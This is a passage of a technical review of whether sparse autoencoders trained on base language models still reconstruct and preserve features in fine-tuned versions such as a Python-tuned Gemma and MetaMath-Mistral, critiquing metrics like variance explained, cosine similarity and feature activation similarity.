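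Kutsyk and colleagues give no unfiltered results, but those of Kissane and colleagues show how much a filter can matter. These are the figures for their base SAEs inside two chat models:

| Chat model | Outliers | L0 | Loss delta | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Left out | 126 | 0.10 | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Included | 170 | 0.14 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | Left out | 18 | 0.24 | 59.2% |
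| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | Included | 46 | 0.70 | −160.2% |

Only about 0.2% of the tokens in each model were outliers, yet including them halved Mistral's variance explained and pushed Qwen's far below zero. The claim that the Mistral SAE transferred to the mathematics model therefore holds only for ordinary tokens.

Kutsyk and colleagues filtered outliers out of the loss and variance measures but not out of L0. Kissane and colleagues' figures imply that each outlier in Mistral-7B-Instruct activated roughly 20,000 features, which raised the average L0 from 126 to 170. If outliers were 0.7% of the mathematics model's tokens, about 1,000 extra features on each would be enough to explain its rise in L0 from 83.37 to 90.22, so the SAE may have been just as sparse as before on ordinary tokens. This explanation is less likely for Gemma, where each outlier would have to activate about 13,000 extra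 features out of 16,384.

Outliers probably don't explain the whole Gemma failure either. Kissane and colleagues' filter removed the beginning-of-sequence tokens in Gemma-2b-it, but their SAE still failed on that model.

### Did the Python training make Gemma worse?

Kutsyk and colleagues write that with another round of fine-tuning on top of Gemma-2b-it, "it's completely expected that the metrics will get even worse".

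The available numbers don't support this. If anything, the failure was milder after the extra round of training. Inside Gemma-2b-it, before any Python training, Kissane and colleagues' base SAE had a loss delta of 6.99 and a variance explained of −1499%, or −14.99 on the scale used above. Inside the Python model, Bloom's SAE had a loss delta of 4.21 and a variance explained of −10.27. Loss recovered was 25% in Gemma-2b-it and 54% in the Python model.

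That doesn't mean the Python training helped, because Kissane and colleagues used a different SAE, layer and test text, and any of these could account for the gap. Without a run of Bloom's SAE on Gemma-2b-it, we can't tell whether the Python stage made reconstruction better or worse.

Kissane and colleagues attribute the poor reconstruction to the unusually large difference in weights between Gemma-2b and Gemma-2b-it, which arose before the fine-tuning on Python. They credit Tom Lieberum, the lead author of *Gemma Scope*, with finding this difference. They did not test which weight changes worsened the reconstruction, or whether the main problem was the length of the activation vectors, their direction or a constant shift.

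### Why accuracy can fall while predictions hold up

For Mistral, variance explained and the loss delta lead to different conclusions. The share of variance the SAE failed to explain rose from 32% to 42%, but inserting the SAE did almost no additional harm to the model's predictions.

The mathematics model's 10-point drop in variance explained is fairly large compared with similar tests. Kissane and colleagues' base SAE lost about 7 points when they moved it from Mistral-7B to the chat model. In Galichin and colleagues' test on chat conversations, changing the model lowered variance explained by only 2 to 3 points. By this measure, the mathematics model differs more from its base model than the small change in loss would suggest.

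Lieberum and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in Gemma 2 9B. They had the instruction-tuned version write 1,024 responses, then rebuilt its activations with SAEs trained on the base model and with SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model. The base SAEs raised the loss by almost as little as the others did, but they were further behind in variance explained.

Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea speculate that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its old features, and also adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. A base SAE would have no directions for the new features, so it would leave their variance unexplained but hardly change the loss. They did not test this directly. They did try rescaling the instruction-tuned activations to the base model's average size, but it didn't help. Since the SAEs already transferred well in Gemma 2, this result does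 not rule out a problem of scale in the original Gemma.

If the hypothesis also holds for Mistral, the SAE would miss the features that mathematics training added, despite the good result. Those are the features someone inspecting the fine-tuned model would most want to find. General text is a poor test of whether the SAE captures them, because the model can predict most of that text without them.

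The loss delta may also understate the damage because fine-tuning made both models worse at predicting general text. An SAE that partly undid the effects of fine-tuning could improve the predictions, which would offset some of its errors. Lieberum and colleagues found some sign of this when inserting a base SAE into the instruction-tuned model sometimes lowered the loss on users' prompts. They explain that instruction training doesn't train a model to predict what users write. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Gao and colleagues used alongside the loss, avoids this problem. It compares the model's predictions with and without the SAE, regardless of the actual next token, so any change in the predictions counts as an error.

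Even an accurate reconstruction may not make an SAE more useful. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to distinguish AI-written from human text. One version used features from the base model Gemma 2 2B, and another used features from a copy they had fine-tuned as a detector. They adapted the SAEs to each model's activations and trained a simple classifier on the features.

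The SAEs for the fine-tuned detector left 3 to 5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11 to 15% for those on the base model. The classifier built on the fine-tuned detector was also better on text similar to the training data, with an F1 score (a measure out of 100 that falls with missed and false detections) of 97.5 against 92.6. But on a test set of less familiar text it scored 76.1, while the classifier built on the base model scored 92.2.

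The fine-tuned detector scored only 75.2 on the unfamiliar text even without an SAE, so the better reconstruction did not cause the worse result. Its SAEs accurately copied activations that already generalised badly. Those activations also seem to have been simpler to copy, since the SAEs used only 7 to 40 features per token, depending on the layer, compared with 49 to 74 for the base model.

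## Did the activations and the individual features stay the same?

Before running any SAE, Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea compared the base and fine-tuned models' activations directly. For each token, they computed the cosine of the angle between the two models' residual-stream vectors at the SAE's layer. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average over all tokens, here called the residual cosine similarity, was 0.6691 for the Gemma pair and 0.9648 for the Mistral pair.

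### What the cosines mean

If a base vector $a$ and its fine-tuned version $b$ have the same length, the size of the change follows from the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$\frac{\lVert a - b \rVert^2}{\lVert a \rVert^2} = 2(1 - \cos\theta)$$

By this calculation, fine-tuning changed the Gemma vectors by about 66% of their squared length and the Mistral vectors by about 7%. The averages correspond to angles of 48 degrees for Gemma and 15 degrees for Mistral.

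Cosine similarity ignores length, and a change in length alone can ruin a reconstruction, as in the toy example. Kutsyk and colleagues also measured the distance between the paired vectors, which depends on length. The Gemma distances were spread around a mean of about 120, while most of the Mistral distances were small.

In both pairs, the cosine similarity was close to 1 for the first token of a text and settled at a lower level within a few tokens. If that first token was the beginning-of-sequence marker, it was also one of the outliers that a transferred SAE reconstructs worst. In that case, high cosine similarity would not guarantee that the SAE works on a token.

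Kutsyk and colleagues hoped to use the cosine similarity to screen the thousands of models on Hugging Face for promising ones, because computing it doesn't require an SAE. They call this an "unproven heuristic", although their summary says that similarity was "highly correlated" with transfer. With only two pairs of models, the correlation is uninformative, because a straight line fits any two points exactly.

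### Similar vectors with different features

A later result shows how the test can mislead. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Ruhaan Chopra fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on single tasks, using 2,000 examples for most of them. One task was MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and another was the school word problems of GSM8K. Chopra then ran 100 unseen examples of each task through the model from before and after the training. He compared the activation vectors, and also the lists of feature strengths that an SAE with 262,144 features computed from them. These are the average cosines at the end of training:

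| Task | What he compared | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Activation vectors | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 |
| MultiNLI | SAE features | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | Activation vectors | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.968 |
| GSM8K | SAE features | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |

(For MultiNLI at layer 22, the paper's introduction gives a feature similarity of 0.509 instead of 0.557.)

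At layer 22, the activation vectors were about as similar as those of the two Mistral models, but the features had changed a great deal. To see how this can happen, suppose in a made-up case that the first coordinate of every activation vector is 10, and only the second varies from token to token. The SAE's decoder offset can supply the constant 10, so the SAE needs only one feature for positive values of the second coordinate and another for negative values. If fine-tuning changes a token's vector from $(10, 1)$ to $(10, -1)$, the cosine between the two vectors is still 0.98, but they have no active feature in common.

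The cosine between the vectors of two unrelated tokens in the same model would show whether there is such a constant part, but Kutsyk and colleagues do not report it. A commenter on the post wrote that in a space with so many dimensions a cosine of 0.96 means "almost identical". That is true compared with random vectors, whose cosine would be near zero, but activation vectors that share a large constant part are similar even within one model.

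Chopra's figures can't be applied directly to Mistral. Layer 22 is near the end of a 26-layer model, and the features changed much less at layer 7, which is closer to the relative depth of the Mistral SAE. But the GSM8K training changed the activations at layer 7 by only 0.8% of their squared length, by the formula above, compared with 7% for MetaMath-Mistral. Chopra also did not report how well the SAE fit, and a poorer fit may account for some of the change in features.

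*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) describes a way to fine-tune CLIP, a model that matches images with text, while penalising changes to its original representations. After fine-tuning, a measure of similarity between the old and new representations was 1.0, its maximum, and the original SAE's reconstruction error was still low. But the overlap in features was only 0.67. Features can therefore change even when the activations look the same and the original SAE still reconstructs them well.

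Galichin and colleagues found the opposite mismatch, in which SAEs could partly rebuild vectors that had moved well away from the base model's. Residual cosine similarity may still help rule out extreme cases such as Gemma-2b. But a value of 0.96 doesn't show that the features survived, so Kutsyk and colleagues had to examine the features themselves.

### How often the features were active

A feature's density is the share of tokens on which it is active. Researchers usually look at the base-10 logarithm of the density, so a value of −2 means the feature is active on one token in a hundred. Features active on more than a tenth of tokens are mostly hard to interpret, and so are those that are almost never active.

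| | Gemma pair | Mistral pair |
|---|---|---|
| Dead features in the base model | 48.1% | 0.76% |
| Dead features in the fine-tuned model | 0.1% | 0.64% |
| Correlation of log densities between the two models | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Mean feature activation similarity | 0.39 | 0.958 |
| Mean logit similarity | 0.952 | 0.9996 |

About 7,900 of the SAE's features were dead in Gemma-2b, but only about 16 were dead in the Python model. In the Mistral pair, the number fell from roughly 500 to 420, although a few live features became dead.

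Kutsyk and colleagues explain why revived features indicate a problem. During training, a feature that isn't useful to the SAE can end up pointing away from every activation, so that it stays at zero and adds nothing to the sparsity penalty. If that feature becomes active in another model, the model must be producing activations in a region that was absent from the SAE's training data. This sign was easy to see in Bloom's SAE because it had so many dead features, but the Mistral SAE had too few to give much evidence about whether the activations had moved into such a region.

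The strengths of the active features also changed in the Gemma pair. On a logarithmic scale, their distribution had one bell-shaped peak in the base model and three separate peaks in the Python model. Kutsyk and colleagues had no good explanation for the three peaks, and they found nothing similar in Mistral.

A feature's density is the share of tokens on which it is active. A feature that is active on 1% of tokens in both models has the same density in each, even if it responds to legal terms in one and to commas in the other. The correlation of 0.94 for Mistral is therefore weak evidence that the features kept their meaning.

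### Whether features were active in the same places

To check whether individual features stayed the same, Kutsyk and colleagues borrowed a test that Anthropic had used to find matching features in different models. For each pair of base and fine-tuned models, they sampled 1,000 "regular" features, with log densities between −5 and −1. They recorded how strongly each feature activated on every token in each model, then computed the correlation between the two lists, called the feature activation similarity. Because both lists came from the same SAE, they could compare each feature with itself instead of searching for a match.

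The Mistral features had a mean similarity of 0.958, and most scored between 0.9 and 1. The Gemma features had a mean of 0.39, but about 10% of them, or roughly 100 of the sample, scored above 0.8. If a rare feature were active on equally many tokens in both models, and always with the same strength, a similarity of 0.39 would mean that about 39% of those tokens were the same.

Kutsyk and colleagues suggest that if the top 10% were interpretable in Gemma-2b, they would most likely remain so in the Python model. They add that the result could be noise, and that they did not have time to read the texts on which the features were active. Some of the scores are based on very little data. A log density of −5 means a feature is active on one token in 100,000, so the sample could include features that were active on only two or three of the 256,000 tokens.

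A score above 0.8 is still unlikely to be a coincidence, because two unrelated rare features would hardly ever be active on the same tokens. A more likely explanation is that any direction would score fairly well, whether or not the SAE had learned it. If we project both models' activation vectors onto many random directions, without applying ReLU or subtracting the mean, the average similarity between their projections is about equal to the residual cosine similarity. By this rough calculation, random directions would score up to about 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. Applying ReLU and subtracting the mean would probably lower these figures, but nobody has measured by how much. The 0.958 for Mistral may therefore mostly reflect the overall similarity already measured by the cosine of 0.9648.

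Other tests of SAEs have turned out to need such a baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while keeping some parts of the SAEs at or near random values. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A language model described each feature, and a second one used the description to predict which texts would activate the feature. These predictions had an accuracy of 0.88 for the restricted SAE and 0.90 for a normal one. The restricted SAE also explained nearly as much variance as the normal one (0.79 against 0.85, in SAEs of another design) and matched it when the researchers used features to edit facts.

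Another version is closer to the transfer test because it fixed the encoder, which determines where each feature is active. The encoder directions were random and were never trained. This SAE did clearly worse, but about 30% of its features still scored above 0.7 for interpretability, where guessing would give 0.5. So a feature can have a neat description even if its encoder direction is random.

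Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general. They did not test fine-tuned models, but a researcher could apply their method here by running the same transfer test on an SAE with a random encoder. If the random-encoder SAE's features had a similarity of 0.95 between the two Mistral models, the result for Engels's SAE would be weak evidence about the features it had learned.

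### Why the logit similarity says little

The second part of the borrowed test concerns a feature's effect on the model's output. A model turns its final residual-stream vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction $d_i$ by the same matrix shows which next tokens the feature favours directly, ignoring everything that the layers in between might do with it:

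$$\ell_i^{\text{base}} = W_U^{\text{base}}\, d_i \qquad\qquad \ell_i^{\text{fine-tuned}} = W_U^{\text{fine-tuned}}\, d_i$$

The logit similarity is the correlation between these two lists. It averaged 0.952 for Gemma and 0.9996 for Mistral. Kutsyk and colleagues at first took the Gemma figure to mean that the transferred features also kept their effects on the output.

That doesn't follow, because the formulas don't use activations from either model. The direction $d_i$ comes from the SAE, which is the same for both models, so only the unembedding matrix can differ. If fine-tuning had left that matrix unchanged, every feature would score exactly 1, even a dead one, and so would a direction chosen at random.

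Kutsyk and colleagues noticed this and added a correction to the post. They wrote that the score shows how little the unembedding matrix changed, and that they had never checked whether the features kept their directions. As support, they reported a ratio of 1.117 between the two Gemma matrices' Frobenius norms (a measure of a matrix's overall size). This is weak evidence, because very different matrices can have the same norm. The correlation of 0.952 is better evidence that the matrices are similar.

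The correction also limits what we can conclude from the 10% of Gemma features that were well preserved. Their activation similarity depends on the encoder, which detects features, so the test does not establish whether the Python model still represents the same concept along the decoder direction $d_i$.

### The activation error of dead features

A correlation is undefined when one of the lists is all zeros, so Kutsyk and colleagues needed another measure for features that were dead in just one of the two models. They sampled up to 100 of these and calculated what they call the activation error:

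$$E_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|\log_{10}\!\big(f_i(x_t^{\text{base}}) + 10^{-10}\big) - \log_{10}\!\big(f_i(x_t^{\text{fine-tuned}}) + 10^{-10}\big)\right|$$

The tiny constant avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The average error was 0.025 for features that were dead only in the base Gemma model and 0.0003 for those dead only in the base Mistral model. Kutsyk and colleagues concluded that the revived features were only slightly active and that a little further training of the SAE could fix them.

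However, the measure depends mostly on how often a feature is active and hardly at all on how strongly. In the model where the feature is dead, the logarithm is always −10. If the feature is also inactive on a token in the other model, that token adds nothing to the sum. If it is active there, the token adds 8 at a strength of 0.01, 10 at a strength of 1 and 12 at a strength of 100, so making the feature 10,000 times stronger raises the token's contribution by only half. The constant is also arbitrary, and a value of $10^{-5}$ would cut the errors roughly in half.

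Dividing the error by 10 gives an estimate of the density. The revived Gemma features were active on about 0.25% of tokens on average, or about 640 of the 256,000, and the Mistral ones on about 8 tokens. The average feature in the Gemma Python model was active on 0.52% of tokens, calculated from the model's L0, so the revived Gemma features were active about half as often. If the sample of 100 is representative, all the revived Gemma features would add about 20 active features per token, which is most of the rise in L0 from 54 to 85.

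The highest strength that any of the 100 features reached in the Python model was 1.1, which is the better evidence that they were weak. The post does not give a typical strength for regular features to compare this with.

Only two Gemma features went from active to dead, with errors of 0.34 and 3.19. By the same estimate, the second had been active on roughly a third of all tokens in Gemma-2b. A feature that dense was probably already hard to interpret.

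### Lost features and changed directions

A commenter suggested looking at features that were active in the base model but dead in the fine-tuned one, which might represent things the fine-tuned model could no longer recognise. Kutsyk replied that a single SAE cannot show this. A feature may stop activating because the model has lost it, or because the model now represents it in another direction, which the old encoder does not detect. He proposed training one SAE on each model and matching their features by where they are active, which does not depend on direction. An unmatched feature would then be new or lost, provided that both SAEs had found every feature in their models, which he called "a pretty strong assumption".

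Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, tried this approach on very small, single-layer models. They trained a base model on English and Python, fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on children's stories, and trained a separate SAE on each model. They counted a feature as persisting if its activations correlated above 0.8 with those of some feature in the other model. Only 959 of the base model's features persisted in either copy, which works out to about 6%. One of these responds to variable assignment. A feature for Python's exception handling had no good match in the Lua model, where the closest candidate's correlation was 0.41.

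Much of such a loss could come from the SAEs rather than the fine-tuning. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random initialization. The two SAEs shared 30% of their features for Llama 3 8B and 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M. SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features. Anyone who follows Kutsyk's proposal would first have to train two SAEs on the base model and measure how many features match without fine-tuning.

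The problem may be smaller than those percentages suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. A feature from one SAE had a close match, by a looser criterion than Paulo and Belrose's, in another about 75% of the time. Most features reappeared in nearly every SAE, but a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Removing features from this smaller group did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions. A comparison of base and fine-tuned models could therefore use only features that reappear reliably across SAEs trained on the base model.

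A crosscoder, a variant of the SAE trained on both models at once, avoids the matching step. It gives each feature one shared strength but a separate decoder vector for each model. If fine-tuning removed a feature, its vector for the fine-tuned model should shrink to zero. If fine-tuning only changed the feature's direction, both vectors should be long but point in different directions.

Crosscoders can also mistake shared features for features specific to one model, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They trained a crosscoder with an L1 penalty on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It assigned 3,176 features to the chat model alone, but most of these were not specific to that model. In some cases, the penalty had shrunk a feature's direction in the base model to zero because the feature was weaker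 there. In others, the crosscoder had used different features to represent the same concept in the base model. A crosscoder that limits the number of active features instead of using an L1 penalty largely avoided both errors.

Work with crosscoders also suggests that features can change direction between related models. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread compared the direction of each shared feature in one model with its direction in the other. The most common cosine was about 1, but lower values were spread broadly. Some of the Gemma features with low similarity may therefore still exist in the Python model, in directions that Bloom's SAE does not detect.
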